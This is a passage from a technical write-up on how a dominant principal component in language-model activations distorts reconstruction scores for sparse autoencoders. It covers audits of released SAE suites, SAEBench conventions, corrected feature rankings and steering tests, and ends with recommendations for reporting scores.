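Total FVU is safer for comparing two SAEs on the same activations. If both reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, the one with 34% less content error also has 34% less total error. Delisle and Tan saw this in Qwen when they removed PC1 before training and added it back to the output. Explained variance, however, rose only from 99.963% to 99.976%, and both figures round to 100.0%.

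If the error along PC1 is not negligible, the rule gives only an upper limit for content FVU. For example, most of the error in the whitened SAEs for Qwen lies along PC1, so the rule gives a content FVU of about 0.78, but the measured value is 0.20. Computing the two parts separately avoids this problem and takes little extra work.

### The audit of released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan computed both scores for 51 released SAEs. The ratio of content FVU to total FVU shows how much the usual score understates the error outside PC1:

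| Release | SAEs | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, normalized activations | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | 24 | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Pythia-160M, 2,049-token contexts | 1 | 1.49 | – |
| Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma-3-1B | 12 | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 6 | 98.8 | 4–220 |

The medians hide large differences between layers. In Gemma Scope, the ratio is 1.04 at layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B and 1.56 at layer 21. All four SAEs at layer 21 have the same ratio to three decimal places, even though the widest has eight times as many features as the narrowest. The rule predicts this, since $w_1$ is a property of the activations.

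A ratio of 2 is enough to reverse a comparison. At the middle layer of Gemma-3-1B, a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 64,000 features has a total FVU of 0.113. A Gemma Scope SAE of the same width, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, has 0.177, which looks clearly worse. But its content FVU is lower, at 0.220 compared with 0.248. (It also uses more features per token, 74 compared with 60, so neither comparison is exact.)

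The low ratio for OpenAI's SAEs depends on where one measures the error. For the same dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 in the normalized space and 10.9 in GPT-2's original space. The normalized score measures how well the SAE does the task it was trained for. Anyone who puts the SAE's output back into the language model needs the score in the original space, because later layers take their input in that space.

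### Context length

The Pythia figure in the table is not comparable with the others. It comes from 2,049-token contexts, whereas the other suites were scored at 128 tokens. Delisle and Tan also tested the Pythia SAE on shorter chunks:

| Context | Tokens scored | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 | 8.1 |
| 128 | All but the first | 80% | 0.040 | 0.203 | 5.0 |
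| 512 | All | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 | 3.0 |
| 512 | All but the first | 55% | 0.086 | 0.191 | 2.2 |
| 2,049 | All | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 | 1.5 |

Every row uses the same SAE. Total FVU is five times higher at 2,049 tokens than at 128, although content FVU is 8% lower. Total FVU rises because first positions, whose large variance is easy to explain, make up a smaller share of the tokens in longer contexts. At 128 tokens, the ratio for this SAE is higher than the median for Gemma Scope 2.

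The small drop in content FVU may have a separate cause. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), EleutherAI's released SAEs for Pythia-160M were trained on contexts of 2,049 tokens. If this SAE is one of those, the longest contexts match its training data best.

Leaving out the first position also makes total FVU look worse. At 128 tokens, it rises from 0.024 to 0.040, an increase of two thirds, while content FVU rises by only 4%. A researcher who sensibly excludes this position may therefore report a worse score for the same SAE.

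### The mean and the formula

Excluding high-norm tokens from the score is not enough if the mean still includes them. In one evaluation, Delisle and Tan scored only tokens below a norm cutoff but kept the mean of all training activations. The standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B then had a total FVU of 0.014 and a content FVU of 0.278, which was still about 20 times as high. For GPT-2, the figures were 0.094 and 0.136.

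The constant offset described earlier causes this by adding variance that the SAE can easily reconstruct. The offset is smaller in GPT-2 than in Qwen, at about 0.7 times the length of an ordinary vector. When Delisle and Tan filtered the *Qwen-Scope* activations, they also removed the long vectors from the data used to estimate the mean and PC1. At layers 7 and 18, this brought the ratio down to about 1.03.

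Evaluation programs also differ in how they average. The FVU used so far divides the summed error by the summed variance. Versions of SAELens and of the benchmark suite SAEBench have instead computed a ratio for each token and averaged the ratios:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\|x_n-\hat{x}_n\|^2}{\|x_n-\mu\|^2}$$

In the earlier example, 99 tokens have length 1 and one has length 40, with the mean near zero. If the SAE misses 10% of the squared length of each ordinary vector and 1% of the long one, dividing the sums gives an FVU of 0.015, and averaging the ratios gives 0.099. The average is close to the error on ordinary tokens because each token has equal weight. But it is not a fraction of the variance, and a token very close to the mean can have a very large ratio. The problem with the mean also affects it, since in Qwen the offset makes the denominators for ordinary tokens far too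 large.

Reconstruction scores are easier to interpret when they are reported separately for different groups of tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which trains SAEs on vision models, reports the FVU for all tokens and for outlier tokens alone. For the base DINOv2 model, the values are 0.039 and 0.001, so the SAE reconstructs the outliers very accurately relative to their variance. The outliers also lower the score for all tokens, so a third score for the ordinary tokens alone would make it clearer how well the SAE reconstructs them.

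### How SAEBench treats special tokens

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight kinds of evaluation and masks BOS, EOS and padding tokens in all of them. Some SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope, were deliberately not trained on these tokens and would be penalized if they were included. But a good score then doesn't show that an SAE reconstructs BOS well, and a bad reconstruction there can harm the model's processing of the rest of the text.

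Of the two models in the benchmark, the mask works better for Gemma-2-2B than for Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding special tokens lowers the PC1 share to about 15%, so total FVU understates content FVU by a factor of less than 1.2. In Pythia-160M, the first token is ordinary text unless the evaluation code adds a BOS token, so the mask would leave it in. Karvonen and colleagues use layer 8 of this model with contexts of 128 tokens. Delisle and Tan found a PC1 share of 87% at that layer, at which total FVU would understate content FVU by a factor of about 8.

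Evaluation also uses shorter contexts than training. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on contexts of 1,024 tokens, so first positions are eight times as common in the evaluation data. In chat models where the turn-end marker is also the EOS token, masking EOS also removes a marker that may carry information.

SAEBench measures the effect on the language model with a score called loss recovered:

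$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{orig}}{H_0 - H_{orig}}$$

$H_{orig}$ is the model's normal next-token loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the SAE spliced in, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. The numerator on the right is the added loss from splicing in the SAE. The denominator can be very large when the model depends on its sinks, because zeroing the activations also removes the sinks. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the normal loss is 2.51 nats, and removing PC1 before SAE training reduced the added loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. If zeroing raised the loss to 12 nats, loss recovered would rise only from 98.8% to 99.3%, so the improvement is much easier to see in the added loss.

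*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows the SAEBench convention when it evaluates SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, excluding the same three kinds of tokens, again at 128 tokens. Explained variance needs particular care in a study of how training changes a model, because it can change if the massive activations grow or shrink, even if the SAE fits the text equally well. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* instead excludes by position, dropping the first position of every packed sequence, whatever token it holds.

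The SAEBench metrics that do not involve reconstruction cannot simply replace those that do. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard but finds two of its metrics too unreliable to use at their standard settings. Both set features to zero and measure the effect on classifiers. Sparse probing seems largely insensitive to PC1. When Delisle and Tan compared SAEs trained with and without PC1, average accuracy over four tasks differed by less than one percentage point in each of eight models.

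### Correcting the importance ranking

High-norm positions also distort importance rankings, but correcting a ranking requires no retraining. One way is to leave the first position out of the ranking loss. This raised top-50 sharing from 4.9% to 80% when the ranking used KL divergence, and from 5.5% to 70% when it used next-token loss. For SAEs trained without PC1, the same exclusion made almost no difference (65.4% and 65.7%), which suggests that it works by removing the influence of tiles. Delisle and Tan tested this only in GPT-2. It would probably help less in Qwen-2.5-7B, where some high-norm tokens occur later in the text.

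A second correction needs no knowledge of positions. Delisle and Tan ranked the features as usual but left out every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01. The table shows the result for the top 50 features, with the average rise in loss from removing one of them:

| Model | Features left out | Sharing before | Sharing after | Rise in loss before | Rise in loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
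| GPT-2 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 0.097 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 0.110 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The features that replace the tiles have much smaller effects, about an eighth as large in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. A study that reports the effect of removing its most important feature could therefore overstate how much the model relies on any single concept.

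The cutoff of 0.01 excludes more features by chance in models with fewer dimensions. In Pythia-70M, which has only 512, about 2.4% of random directions would exceed it, compared with about 0.6% in GPT-2. Delisle and Tan left out 3.9% of Pythia-70M's features, so many of those may be unrelated to PC1. The filter also removes any canonical feature, which is both important and reproducible, so it is unsuitable for studying the sink itself.

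### Testing the corrected rankings on grammar

Reproducible features are not necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected rankings help with steering. They built prompts in which the next word should be "is" or "are", such as "The key near the cabinets". The donor prompt changes the number of the subject ("The keys near the cabinets"), and the control prompt changes only the other noun. They used separate examples to choose five of the top 50 features in each ranking, then copied those features' values from the donor into the original prompt. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preferred verb and the same edit from the control prompt did not.

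With the usual ranking, the edits never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When Delisle and Tan left out the features aligned with PC1, the edits succeeded 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. Doubling the strength of the edit raised these rates to 49%, 73% and 47%, while the rates with the usual ranking stayed at or near zero. A single feature accounted for nearly all of the success, so the features aligned with PC1 had evidently kept it out of the top 50.

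The correction did not help everywhere. Gemma-2-2B had a success rate of about 65% with either ranking, and Pythia-160M had none with either. A second version of the experiment covered more models and applied the edits to the SAE's reconstruction:

| Model | Usual ranking | Without PC1-aligned features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 34% |
| Pythia-70M | 75% | 75% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 67% |
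| Pythia-6.9B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 56% |

Pythia-160M now improves, perhaps because the first version edited only the final token in that model. In Pythia-70M, Llama and the Gemma models, the usual top 50 already contained a feature that controls the verb, and the correction had little to add. Pythia-6.9B is the most informative failure. The correction raised its top-50 sharing from 4% to 96%, yet not one edit succeeded. (The results for this model, Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B come from one seed each.)

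Delisle and Tan also tried a harder task, in which the model must identify which of two named people receives something. The correction raised the success rate from 0.4% to 12% in GPT-2, but no other model exceeded about 3% with any ranking. Removing tiles from a ranking makes room for other features, but a general importance ranking may still miss those that matter for a particular task.

### Should PC1 count toward the score?

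Content FVU ignores PC1, so an SAE could have a content FVU of zero and still ruin the language model's predictions by reconstructing PC1 badly. The losses without PC1 showed that the model needs this signal, whereas removing the second principal component had no measurable effect in Qwen-2.5-7B.

But errors along PC1 need not count in proportion to its variance. Suppose an SAE made every PC1 coefficient in Qwen 1% too small. RMSNorm would cancel almost all of the change at the sinks, and activations at ordinary tokens would shift by only about 4% of their length. This nearly harmless error would still raise total FVU as much as losing 9% of all the variance outside PC1.

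PC1 also carries little of the information that people usually want from an SAE. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognize sentiment, news topics and emotions from a model's activations. In Qwen, average accuracy was 86.2% with PC1 and 86.3% without it. Classifiers given only the PC1 coefficient reached 38 to 40% in the eight models tested, not far above the roughly 35% expected from guessing. PC1 does help identify a token's position. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear prediction of position explained 97% of the variance in position with PC1 and 68% without it, as one would expect if the signal marks the start of the text.

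The best answer to the objection is to report the error along PC1 separately and judge whether it is small enough by the splice cost, which is the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The LessWrong post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* makes a related distinction between two tests of a faithful reconstruction. One is squared error, and the other is whether the model's next-token predictions stay about the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Splice cost applies the second test directly, so an error along PC1 counts only as far as it affects the predictions.

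### What to report with a score

Someone else can interpret or reproduce a reconstruction score only if the following details accompany it:

- The tokens included, with the exact exclusion rule and the share of tokens it removes. State whether the mean and PC1 were recomputed after the exclusion.
- The context length, and whether each context holds one document or several.
- The BOS setting. In Gemma-2-2B, running the text without BOS would raise total FVU almost fourfold if content FVU stayed the same.
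- The space of measurement, either the model's original activations or a normalized version, and whether the FVU divides two sums or averages a ratio over tokens.
- Total FVU, content FVU and the PC1 share, first on all positions and then without the high-norm ones.
- The splice cost in nats, both for all predictions and without the first one in each text. State whether the SAE's output replaced the activations at excluded positions or the model kept its own.
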